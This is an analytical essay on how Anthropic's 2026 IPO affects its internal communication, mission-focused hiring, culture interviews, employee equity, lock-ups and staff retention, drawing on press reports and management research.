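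Some of this applied before the IPO. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which listed earlier in 2026, more than $1 billion a month for computing power. An employee who heard at a DVQ that the deal was about to end could have broken the law by selling SpaceX shares, whether or not Anthropic was listed. In 2024 a jury found a drug-company employee liable for a related kind of trade. After learning that a larger firm was buying his employer, he bought options in a similar company whose shares he expected to rise on the news.

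Shareholder lawsuits may affect Amodei's style more than any of these rules. If investors claim that Anthropic misled them, their lawyers can demand internal messages and look for places where he told staff one thing and the public another. Blunt language isn't illegal in itself, but Amodei's method relies on talking differently inside the company than outside it, and in court that difference can look like evidence that he knew his public statements were misleading.

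### One unreleased model, before and after the listing

Suppose a new Anthropic model does far better than expected in tests. It is due out in six weeks, and Amodei thinks it will add billions of dollars in sales, but the results of one safety test worry him.

| When he speaks | What he could tell the whole staff | What limits him |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, private company | Test results, launch date, sales forecast and the safety worry | Mainly the risk of a leak |
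| June to November 2026, preparing and selling shares | Results, launch plans and the safety worry, so far as staff need them for their work, but no sales forecast or talk of what shares may be worth | A leak could look like publicity for the IPO, or show that the prospectus left something out |
| After 19 November 2026, listed | The same facts as in February, if the company stops staff from trading until it announces them; otherwise only general plans and what is already public | Insider trading law and possible lawsuits |

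So the law would still let him give the February talk after the listing, but he would have to treat everyone who heard it as an insider. That is simple enough with a team of 50, but very inconvenient with 5,300 people who may want to sell their shares. A lock-up makes this easier while it lasts, because it stops insiders selling for a period after an IPO. The tempting solution is to tell the team about the model and leave it out of the DVQ.

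A minor update to an existing model probably wouldn't be material, so Amodei could discuss it much as before. The safety worry is harder because he says a leader should acknowledge such problems, but if it might delay a major launch, news of it could also move the share price. He could honestly tell staff that he can't discuss the results yet, and explain how the company will decide whether to release the model. That would avoid corpo speak, but employees would have to take more on trust than they did in February.

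Google's history suggests that frank meetings can continue for years after a listing. Its founders held a company-wide question session called TGIF, usually every week, and kept it going after the IPO in 2004. In November 2019, when Google had more than 100,000 employees, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cut the meetings to once a month and narrowed them to products and business strategy. In his email to staff, which several news outlets published, he blamed a "coordinated effort" to share what was said with people outside the company. He also wrote that about a quarter of employees watched in a given week, down from 80% a decade earlier.

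## Hiring for the mission while the staff doubles

Amodei's talks and posts can influence people only once they work at Anthropic, and in 2026 at least 85 new employees arrived each week. By 30 September, at least 53% of the staff had been there for less than eight months. If a tenth of those employed in February had left by then, the share was 58%.

The share of new staff would be even higher, at 62% of the September total, using the early February figure from *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (Olson, 2026). That figure was probably a little out of date, since Anthropic had already reached 2,300 employees by the end of 2025.

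The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The headcounts support his estimate, since more than half of the September staff joined after mid-February. The median could hardly have been much above nine months when he published the estimate on 19 November, and further hiring would have lowered it. Kedrosky thinks having so many recent arrivals could strain a company that presents itself as mission-driven.

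Anthropic has had a higher share of newcomers before. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reported that it grew from 85 employees to 300 in a year, so at least 72% of the 300 were new. But 85 people can know one another, and the founders could still recruit in person. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls visiting the office in late 2022 while considering a junior job. A co-founder took him aside after lunch for a long talk about how to make AI go well, and Vendrov thinks that was when he decided to join. Each of the seven founders would have needed to hold a dozen such talks a week to reach every new employee in 2026, not counting talks with candidates who said no.

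New employees learn much of a company's culture by watching what colleagues do when acting on its values means giving something up. Someone who has seen a manager postpone a launch over a worrying test result has a good idea of what "responsible" means there. If Anthropic had spread its newcomers evenly, then for about one in seven employees, the three closest colleagues would all have been newcomers too. It surely didn't, so some teams may have nobody who worked at the company the previous winter.

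Some of the other 47% were fairly new too. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) reports that the company had tripled in a year, so at most a third of the staff had been there for more than twelve months. Many newcomers were learning the culture from people who had only recently learned it.

### Who is arriving

Junior jobs also make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study the company published about its own workforce. Wallstreetcn's summary puts the share at 27% at the start of 2025 and 9% in 2026. Teams that used Claude heavily found that it could do much of the routine coding they used to give beginners.

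Hiring experienced staff probably makes a culture harder to pass on. People in their first job take many of their habits from it, whereas an engineer with ten years at a larger company arrives with habits of her own. But she may also have seen a culture go wrong and recognise the signs.

Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise in a particular field. By August, AI agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Someone who directs several agents makes many decisions that no colleague sees, so Anthropic depends more on that person's judgment, and newcomers have fewer chances to learn by watching how those decisions are made. Employees also have limited attention for their agents' work. Wilmers and colleagues found that non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything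 their agents produce.

Anthropic's vacancies in August were mostly outside research. Of more than 500 open roles, about 90 were in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). A salesperson can believe in the mission as sincerely as a safety researcher, but has fewer chances to act on it and a sales target that conflicts with it.

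### The published values and the culture interview

Candidates can read what Anthropic wants before they apply. In 2025 its website listed seven values, including "Hold light and shade" (keep both the dangers and the benefits of AI in view), "Do the simple thing that works" and "Put the mission first". Fore quotes the company's explanation that a shared mission lets people act quickly together instead of "being pulled in multiple directions by competing goals".

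Publishing the values may deter applicants who find this kind of talk tiresome, which avoids some unnecessary interviews. But it doesn't show which applicants hold the values, because a candidate can learn seven phrases in ten minutes, and it gives anyone who wants to fake enthusiasm most of what they need to say.

The culture interview is supposed to go deeper. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), every candidate has one with an employee the company has nominated to conduct it. Interviewers have suggested questions but don't have to follow a script. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held these interviews "since day one". In November, Dario Amodei said he weighs cultural fit as heavily as technical skill and looks for people with low egos who work well in teams and care about the public good, according to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026).

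One interview question is about a moral quandary the candidate has faced and how they handled it. It seems to be a good question, because a candidate who invents a story has to keep the details consistent while the interviewer asks who objected, what the candidate gave up and what happened afterwards. Anthropic also needs people who notice a moral problem at work before somebody else points it out, and the question tests for that.

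The interview's weak point may be the supply of interviewers. If Anthropic held three culture interviews for each person it hired (an invented ratio), it needed about 255 a week between February and September. At two a week each, it would need nearly 130 interviewers. Either a small group of experienced people spent a lot of time interviewing, or recent hires were judging who would fit a culture they had known for only a few months. Unscripted questions make this worse because interviewers rely more on their own sense of a good answer.

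### If the stock went to zero

The best-known interview question is about money. One applicant told Axios that an interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the decision sent the stock to zero. Other applicants remember a milder version about safety trade-offs that might reduce revenue, probably because interviewers word it differently.

Fore presents the question as a response to the coming IPO. The IPO made the question more pointed, but it can't be the whole reason for asking it, because posts on Blind, an anonymous site where employees discuss their companies, show that candidates were getting it in 2025. Two former employees told Axios that the question wasn't previously part of the interview, but they may have left before then. Amodei seems to share the worry behind it. A source told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees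 are joining for the right reasons.

Interviewers presumably want to find out whether a candidate would support a costly safety decision or fight it. But candidates lose nothing by giving the answer Anthropic wants to hear, so the value of asking depends almost entirely on how many people can fake that answer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70 of 100 candidates care mainly about the mission and 30 mainly about the money, and that 63 of the 70 give a good answer. If 24 of the 30 can also give one, mission-driven candidates make up 72% of those who pass, barely more than their 70% share of applicants. If only nine of the 30 can, the share is 88%.

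Most candidates can probably prepare for the question now that the press has reported it. Some already spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, which is cheap compared with base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers. Much of that coaching consists of mock interviews with engineers and may not cover moral questions, but anyone willing to pay for it will have read about this one.

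The question may also penalise honesty. A writer on Blind says they told the interviewer that "no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0", and that they preferred a business that could do good and sustain itself. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Hardly anyone would be happy to see their savings disappear, so it matters more whether they would go along with the decision anyway. A person who admits to minding the loss may be more trustworthy than one who claims not to. The writer doesn't mention whether Anthropic made an offer, so the interviewer may have liked the answer better than it seemed.

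A real sacrifice is harder to fake than an answer about a hypothetical crash. An Anthropic recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. A binding pledge of that kind would reveal much more about a candidate, though it would also favour people who were already well off. Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay is a much weaker test, since accepting the first offer is no great hardship at those salaries.

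Wilmers and colleagues had access to the scorecards interviewers fill in when they decide whom to hire. Anthropic could test whether its interview works by comparing the culture scores on such scorecards with what people did later, such as whether they reported problems with a model. Without such a comparison, the interview is best thought of as a way of telling candidates what the company will expect of them, which has some use even if it filters out almost nobody.

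### A message for the companies they turned down

In a blog post on 30 November, Amodei wrote that many candidates joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, which he called X. He asked each of them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X." *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (Fore, 2026) reports that he had already said at a conference in 2024 that new hires should write up a list of their reasons. After five such lists, he said, the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

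This uses recruitment to further the "race to the top", and it could plausibly work. Losing five engineers it wanted is harder for a rival to ignore than an essay about safety. But the rival has to believe the reasons the engineers give. Someone who turned down a lower offer could cite safety to be polite or to please a new boss, and the rival's recruiters will know which offer was larger. Amodei asks only people who joined because of X to tell rivals why, so rivals don't get a list of reasons from those who came for the shares.

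Amodei says that in many cases the messages have led rivals to look more closely at Anthropic's policies. This may well be true, but Fore's account gives no example of a company that changed a policy as a result, and rivals had their own reasons to copy a popular practice. The request might have more effect on the people who write the lists. Having told another employer in writing that they chose Anthropic for its safety work, they may be more willing to complain if Anthropic later neglects that work.

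It could therefore backfire. If X was Anthropic's pledge to stop training, which it dropped in February, people who joined because of that pledge have a written record of why they should be disappointed.

### Firms that hired for fit in the 1990s

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies began in 1994 and followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley to study whether companies that choose people for cultural fit do better. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan) described the first 100 firms. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) gives the fullest results, from 177 independent firms tracked until June 2001.

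The researchers asked a founder of each firm what model of the organisation he or she had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive what the model was now. They obtained both answers for 156 firms. They then searched news reports, company filings and share-price records to learn which firms failed or went public, and how their market value changed afterwards. The answers differed on why employees would stay, how the firm would choose them and what would guide their work. Five combinations came up repeatedly.

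| Model | Why people stay | What the firm selects for | What guides the work | Firms that began with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | Cultural fit | Colleagues and culture | 11 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 |
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 49 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 |
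| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 5 |

The other 70 firms didn't fit any of these models exactly, and Anthropic might not either. The company Amodei describes is closest to the commitment model, but it also competes for the best researchers and gives them a lot of autonomy, as a star firm does.

None of the 11 commitment firms failed, and they listed at more than three times the rate of engineering firms. This is encouraging for Amodei, but 11 firms is a very small sample. About a fifth of the other firms failed, and at that rate there was still about a 9% chance that all 11 would survive, by a crude calculation that ignores differences in age and industry. After listing, the commitment firms' market value grew no faster than that of engineering firms, while that of star firms grew fastest.

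Firms that changed their model failed at about three times the rate of those that kept it, while bringing in an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference to survival. Among the 42 firms that listed during the study, market value grew 5% a month more slowly at those that changed their model under existing leaders, which compounds to a nearly sixfold gap over three years. The gap was smaller, at 3% a month, when the change came with an outside chief executive. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the  people who made the original understanding with them, who at Anthropic would be the founders, are the ones who change it.

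In a 2007 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hannan said that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company gets larger, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model "proves to be dangerous". By this account, a company with 5,300 employees and six levels of managers should already be under pressure to adopt formal procedures.

However, the warning is weaker than it looks for a company like Anthropic. Four of the 11 commitment firms had already moved away from their founders' model when the researchers interviewed them, and none of those four failed. The higher failure rate comes entirely from firms that began with a different model.

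It is also unclear how much of the damage the change itself did. Hannan told the business school that firms often change how they manage people to cut costs, and that some tightened control under pressure from investors when money was short. Such a firm might have failed anyway. He and his colleagues looked for signs of this and found that only industry, revenue and age predicted a change of model. They had allowed for all three, but they accept that they can't rule out a hidden cause.

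Anthropic resembles these firms in some respects. They were at most ten years old when they entered the study, they paid people partly in shares, and their employees could easily find work elsewhere. The study also covered a boom and the crash that followed. But Anthropic is much larger. A firm needed only ten employees to qualify, and average revenue in the failure analysis was about $94 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

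The study's outcomes are a worse fit for Anthropic than the size of its firms. Commitment firms did best at going public and staying in business, but those results matter less to Anthropic now that it has listed and is in no obvious danger of closing. None of the outcomes measures whether a firm kept to its purpose, so a firm that abandoned its founders' goals could still count as a complete success if it kept managing its employees in the same way.

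Commitment in the Stanford sense also means attachment to the company, while Anthropic selects for belief in a cause, and an employee can have one without the other. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over the dangers of AI, two months before any of his equity would have vested. Someone attached mainly to the company would have been less likely to leave. His resignation shows that Anthropic had hired at least one person of the kind the stock-to-zero question is supposed to find, who put his beliefs ahead of a fortune, but couldn't keep him.

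### Too much belief, or too little

Hiring for belief could leave Anthropic with people who all make the same mistakes. In *Mission as Management*, an admiring essay on the company's culture, Meyer lists insularity as the first risk and warns that deeply shared beliefs produce "equally extraordinary blind spots". Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Washington Post on the "constellation of beliefs" that Amodei's writing has established among the staff. Olson calls the mission "a kind of ideology" but also credits it for the company's efficiency, which included launching more than 30 products and features in January.

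What she observed has drawbacks as well as benefits. People who agree on the goal waste less time arguing about it and can therefore build powerful AI faster, though some of them joined Anthropic because they wanted it built carefully. If they all assume that a careful company must stay at the frontier, interviewers who reward agreement will seldom hire anyone who doubts it.

Anthropic's defenders answer that its staff argue all the time. Its head of growth says that people "just argue with Dario" on Slack, according to AllMind's *Anthropic's head of growth says the company culture is so open*. This supports what a person close to Amodei told The Information, although an executive is hardly neutral. The staff may also be less alike than the critics suppose. Nolan sorts them into true believers, effective altruists and people hoping to profit from the IPO, and nobody could hire 2,800 people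 in under eight months who all thought the same way. Still, people can argue fiercely about how to carry out a plan without questioning the plan itself. A better test of the interview is whether a strong candidate who thinks Anthropic shouldn't be building frontier models could pass it.

Hiring for skill alone has the opposite problem. With the average employee's stake worth more than $40 million at the IPO price, a company that asked only about ability would attract many people who came for the money, and they would have a financial reason to resist any decision that threatened the value of their shares. The usual reply, which seems right for most jobs, is that people can want both the money and the mission, and that someone who came for the money may still do careful work. Skill also matters to safety, because someone who believes in the mission but misreads a test result can do as much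 harm as someone who doesn't care and ignores it.

Anthropic would probably do better to test belief in the mission more strictly for some jobs than for others. Belief matters a great deal for the few hundred people who can delay a release, run the safety tests or promote others, so they should face long interviews with experienced colleagues and careful checks on how they behaved in earlier jobs. An accountant who privately thinks the mission is overblown does little harm and might occasionally ask a useful question.

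## Paying employees and keeping them once they are rich

An interviewer can only ask candidates how they would feel about losing a fortune, but by the end of November 2026 nearly everyone at Anthropic had one, at least on paper. Amodei needs these employees to stay and to support decisions that might cost them money. These aims conflict, because shares that employees can't yet sell give them a reason to stay but also a reason to resist anything that might lower the share price. Selling the shares makes them financially free to speak their minds, but also to leave.

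### Fixed levels and Meta's offers

Anthropic assigns each new employee a level that determines their pay, and it doesn't negotiate. Amodei explained the system on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast in July 2025, while Meta was hiring aggressively for a new AI laboratory. Altman had claimed that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people could expect anything like that.

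Amodei said he had told his staff on Slack that Anthropic would not respond to Meta's offers one by one. He argued that an employee should not be paid ten times as much as an equally talented colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg had thrown a dart at a board and hit their name. He thought Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in the mission.

Research on pay gives Amodei's fairness argument decent support. In *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card and colleagues told randomly chosen employees of the University of California about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the typical person in their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more inclined to look for another job, while those who earned more became no happier. *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), by Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani,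 tests a situation closer to the one Amodei describes. When Indian factory workers were given unequal pay for a month, attendance and output fell, except where workers could easily see that the better-paid person produced more.

People seem to mind pay gaps much more when they can't explain them. This helps Amodei when a rival's offers are arbitrary, but helps him less when a researcher is far better than everyone else on the same level. Colleagues in a small research team often know who that researcher is.

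Matching offers fairly would have been ruinous. If Anthropic had matched one offer of $100 million and paid the same to 50 equally skilled colleagues (an invented number), the total would have been more than half its 2025 revenue. Anthropic lost some people by refusing. Zuckerberg's first announced list of 11 recruits included one from Anthropic, Joel Pobar, and seven from OpenAI, which was a much larger company. Fixed levels also require Anthropic to judge candidates correctly before they have worked there, and an employee placed too low has more reason than most to consider an offer from Meta.

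Staying at Anthropic turned out to be very lucrative for employees who refused Meta's offers. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price. A $5 million stake at the earlier valuation would have grown to as much as $120 million, before dilution from new shares. These employees might have believed in the mission, the stock or both, so their refusals alone are not proof of loyalty.

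### Same level, different year

The rise in value also undid some of the fairness the levels were meant to protect. Suppose Anthropic gave two equally skilled engineers on the same level $1 million of shares each, one in March 2025 and the other in February 2026. At the IPO price, and again ignoring dilution, the first grant would be worth about $24 million and the second about $4 million. That sixfold gap is not very far from the tenfold gap Amodei called unfair.

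A good defence of this is that the first engineer took more risk and everybody could see the rule in advance. Still, neither engineer could have known how much 11 months would matter, and to the second one the result may look a lot like luck. Kedrosky, the investor who estimated the staff's median tenure, also raised concerns about the unequal results from stock, according to EconoTimes.

Google warned investors in its 2004 prospectus that the IPO might create disparities in wealth among employees, which could harm the company's culture and employees' relations with each other. Anthropic can't fix this problem by changing its levels, because the levels don't cause it.

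### Early sales and donations

Anthropic's employees could sell some of their shares before the IPO. In May 2025, The Information reported that the company would buy back shares from people who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20% of their equity, capped at $2 million, at a $61.5 billion valuation. Bloomberg reported plans for another sale in February 2026, at a valuation of at least $350 billion. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, an article from June, also mentions employees who had sold some of their shares privately to investors.

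Letting employees sell some of their stock early probably helps with the culture problem. Someone with $2 million in the bank can support delaying a product more comfortably than someone whose wealth is all in company stock. The limits on these sales also meant that nobody could sell everything and leave. But anyone who sold in 2025 gave up most of the later gain, so the most cautious employees did worst financially.

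Anthropic has also matched employees' donations of equity. In job advertisements in 2023, it offered a three-to-one match on up to half of an employee's grant. In later advertisements, it reduced this to a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. For a grant of 100 shares, the maximum match fell from 150 shares to 25. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars.

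A pledge like this may make an effective altruist worry more about the share price, even though it leaves less of her own money in the stock. Take an employee with $20 million of shares who pledges half of them under the old terms. She keeps $10 million, and her chosen charities can expect $40 million. If the price falls by 10%, she loses $1 million and the charities lose $4 million. Without the pledge, she would have lost $2 million and the charities nothing. If she cares about those charities as much as about herself, the pledge gives her two and a half times as much at stake in the share price, and she can see protecting it as virtuous.

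### The founders' 80%

The seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports an estimate that each founder's equity would be worth about $19.9 billion at the listing. At that value, the pledges would total about $111 billion, and each founder would keep about $4 billion.

Amodei gave his reasons in the January essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He thought people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power". So far, wealth seems easier to give away than power. Amodei votes the shares that two charities hold, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A charity in that position can sell its shares and spend the money without ever having had a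 say in the company.

The pledge matters for culture mainly because staff can compare it with what the founders do. A founder who asks an engineer to accept a costly delay is more credible if he has promised away most of his own gain. But until the founders transfer the shares, employees have to trust that they will. Even a founder who keeps only 20% would still have about $4 billion.

The founders took some money out at the IPO. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 23,648,646 shares for sale by existing holders, worth $1.96 billion at $83 each. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, attributes that total to the seven founders, including about $280 million each for Dario and Daniela Amodei. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) gives nearly the same figure.

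Tangermann's headline is unfair about the timing. The amendment giving the number of shares on sale is dated 17 November, two days before trading began. The founders sold in the offering itself, not in response to the shares' fall below $83 within the following week. They sold only about 1.4% of each founder's estimated stake. Still, $280 million is a lot of money for someone who warns about concentrated wealth, and Tangermann concedes that nobody can tell what the motive was.

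### What the employees' equity is worth

Anthropic's employees hold stock options, which let them buy shares at a price fixed when the options were granted, and restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares once they meet conditions such as time served. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) took the number of options and RSUs from the final prospectus, along with the average purchase price under the options, $2.91 a share. The calculations below use the $83 offer price.

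| | Options | RSUs | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 1,774,342,693 | 1,026,660,010 | 2,801,002,703 |
| Value at $83 | $147.3 billion | $85.2 billion | $232.5 billion |
| Cost of buying the shares | $5.2 billion | None | $5.2 billion |
| Value after that cost, before tax | $142.1 billion | $85.2 billion | $227.3 billion |
| Divided by 5,300 employees | $26.8 million | $16.1 million | $42.9 million |

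The average is $43.9 million before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. Taxes would reduce either figure a lot, since California's top state and federal income tax rates add up to about 50%.

*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives similar inputs, based on a filing from before the final prospectus. It reports about 1.8 billion options at the same $2.91, but a larger number of other awards, more than 1.1 billion, which would add at least $6 billion to the total. The final prospectus is the better source, and the difference is too small to change the overall conclusion.

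The average of $42.9 million is calculated correctly, but it is a poor guide to what any one employee has because early grants dominate it. If $83 a share corresponds to a company worth $1.5 trillion, then $2.91 corresponds to one worth about $53 billion, which is less than the valuation investors paid in March 2025. Companies can usually price employees' options somewhat below what investors pay, so some of the grants may have been made after that. Even so, most of the options must have gone to people who joined when Anthropic was a small fraction of its present size. It had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026).

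EconoTimes points out that none of the RSUs in the table had met their service condition by 19 November, so employees will receive that $85.2 billion only if they stay. Some options may be unvested too. Some option holders may also have left, in which case dividing the total by the current staff of 5,300 overstates the average holding per employee.

However, the table counts only outstanding awards, so it leaves out shares that employees already own, such as those they bought by exercising options years ago. It could therefore greatly understate the holdings of some of the richest early employees.

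### How many people have more than $100 million

Two outside estimates show how wealth is spread among employees better than the average does. CNBC estimated that at least 400 early employees have $100 million or more, according to Fore. Hill.com used a model to estimate that 600 do, and that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million. CNN published the Hill.com estimates. IANS repeats the 600 and 2,800 figures without naming their source and adds that about 5,100 people, or 96% of the staff, are millionaires on paper. Because the figures match, the CNN and IANS reports probably rely on the same model and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

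If Hill.com is right, slightly more than half the staff have over $10 million, and the median employee has only a little more than that, about a quarter of the average. If, to use invented numbers, the 2,200 people with between $10 million and $100 million had $30 million each, and the 2,300 millionaires below them had $4 million each, the top 600 would hold about two-thirds of the $232.5 billion, or about $260 million each.

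Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gives a much larger total, reporting that staff gained $430 billion "overnight". That can't be the value of the awards in the prospectus. Revaluing those awards at the first day's closing price of $97.17 gives $272 billion, and adding the founders' stakes at the same price brings the total to about $435 billion, which may be how Fore reached the figure. Either way, very little of it was an overnight gain, because the company had been worth $965 billion in May and many employees had held their equity for years.

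### When employees may sell

Lock-ups normally last about six months, but Anthropic staggered its own. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* described a plan to let existing holders sell some stock in the offering and then keep them locked up for longer than usual. The terms in the table come from Fore, Tangermann and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), which drew on the amendment of 10 November.

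| Date | Who may sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| From 19 November 2026 | Employees, former employees, consultants, and directors and officers who aren't founders | Up to 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, at most 316 million shares |
| About 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February | Holders of other restricted shares | Varies, with caps and conditions |
| After the results for 2026 | Employees who aren't founders | Another 35% |
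| After first-quarter results | Founders | Up to 29% |

The four dates in the second row fall 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus, counted here from 18 November, when Anthropic set its price.

At $83 each, 316 million shares are worth $26 billion. Those shares equal more than a quarter of the 1.127 billion that Anthropic (2026) reported for the whole offering, so the cap protects new investors as well as limiting employees. If 316 million is exactly 10% of the group's locked-up shares, the group holds about 3.16 billion, more than all the awards in the prospectus. The extra shares are presumably ones that people already own, which supports the suspicion that the $232.5 billion figure is incomplete.

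The staggered lock-up is probably better for morale than a single date. Employees at the AI chip maker Cerebras who held on to their shares after its IPO saw them fall sharply over six months, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Someone who can sell a tenth on the first day has less reason to feel trapped. Staggering also means that employees don't all become free to sell on the same day and start thinking about what to do next.

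Anthropic considered going further and requiring ordinary employees to sell through preset plans, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. In these plans, called 10b5-1 plans after the SEC rule that permits them, an employee instructs a broker in advance to sell certain amounts on certain dates or at certain prices. She must give the instructions when she has no inside information, and the sales then go ahead whatever she learns later. This would suit the way Amodei runs the company, because he could tell 5,300 people about an unreleased model at a DVQ without blocking sales by those whose plans were already in place. Staff would also no longer have to wonder every day whether to sell.

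### What prospectuses warn about staff and culture

Companies often warn in their prospectuses that employees who have become rich may leave. In its 2012 prospectus, Facebook told investors that many employees would soon receive large amounts of stock, and that this wealth could affect their decisions about whether to stay.

Besides having to keep employees once they are rich, Anthropic has the more unusual problem that even people "within our organization", as its prospectus acknowledges, worry about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

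A Facebook engineer with $20 million might leave because she was tired or wanted to start something of her own, while an equally rich Anthropic researcher might leave because she thinks the work is dangerous and no longer needs the salary. Ordinary retention tools, such as another grant of shares, do much less to keep her. They could even retain the wrong people, since the employees most easily persuaded by more stock are the ones Anthropic's interviewers try to avoid hiring.

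### What happened at other companies after they listed

Comparing listed companies with private ones reveals little about the effects of listing, because companies choose to list at a particular stage. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) instead compares technology-heavy American firms that all filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003. About 1,500 of them completed it, and about 320 withdrew and stayed private.

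Withdrawal isn't random either, since a firm might pull out after bad news about its products. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq during the two months after each firm filed. Firms were more likely to withdraw when the index fell in those weeks, and a brief dip should have little to do with how good a firm's research will be five years later. This let him isolate the firms that stayed private because the market happened to fall.

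The firms that listed filed about as many patents as before, but the quality of those patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% compared with firms that stayed private. Inventors were more likely to leave after a completed IPO, and those who stayed produced less influential work. Listed firms partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying patents and companies.

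Inventors may have left because they could afford to, or because managers who worried about the share price stopped backing risky projects. Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders, which suggests that shareholder pressure was at least part of the cause. Anthropic should face less of that pressure than the average company because its founders keep much of the control. But its risk of losing people because they can afford to leave is about as high as any company's has ever been.

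In *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie used US Census records that link workers to employers to study where people go when they leave a newly listed firm. They allowed for the fact that firms choose when to list. After a successful IPO, more employees left for start-ups, while departures to established firms did not change. They attribute this largely to wealth, because an employee whose shares have paid off can tolerate the risk of a new company or help to fund one.

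That evidence suggests Anthropic should worry less about losing staff to Meta than about staff leaving to pursue their own ideas. The effect on Anthropic's mission would depend on what they did next. A researcher who left to start an independent testing laboratory could do more for safety than she did as one of 5,300 employees, but one who started a rival with weaker safeguards would make the AI race harder for everyone.

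Neither study fits Anthropic closely. Patents are a crude measure of research, and most of the firms were far smaller than Anthropic and made their employees far less rich. The studies also didn't examine whether the people who left were the ones who cared most about the company's mission, and losing those people would harm Anthropic most.

Unvested shares should slow departures, but perhaps only for a while. In *The Option to Quit* (2018), Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep studied firms that gave large option grants to employees in general. Turnover fell at first, then rose in the third year after the grant by about as much as it had fallen in total, so the options had mostly postponed departures.

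### Whether people are leaving

On the morning of the listing, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information published *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* After two weeks of trading, it is too early to answer that question. The best-known recent departure is still Coxon's in September, and he can't have left because he had become rich, since none of his equity had vested.

If nobody resigned in November, that wouldn't prove much, because employees could sell at most a tenth of their holdings and many probably couldn't sell anything. Start-ups commonly make new employees wait a year before any of their equity vests, and Coxon's case suggests that Anthropic does something similar. If everyone who joined after mid-February faces a one-year wait, more than half of the September workforce had no vested shares on the day the company listed.

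Their first shares would arrive between February and September 2027, after the results for 2026 have released another 35% for longer-serving colleagues. Departures in those months will be more informative than anything before then, especially if Anthropic publishes them by year of joining. A rise among people who joined in 2023 would suggest that wealth was the reason. If people with most of their shares still unvested started leaving, money would be a poor explanation, and the company would have to ask what they had seen there that made them leave.

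## Writing the mission into share classes and board seats

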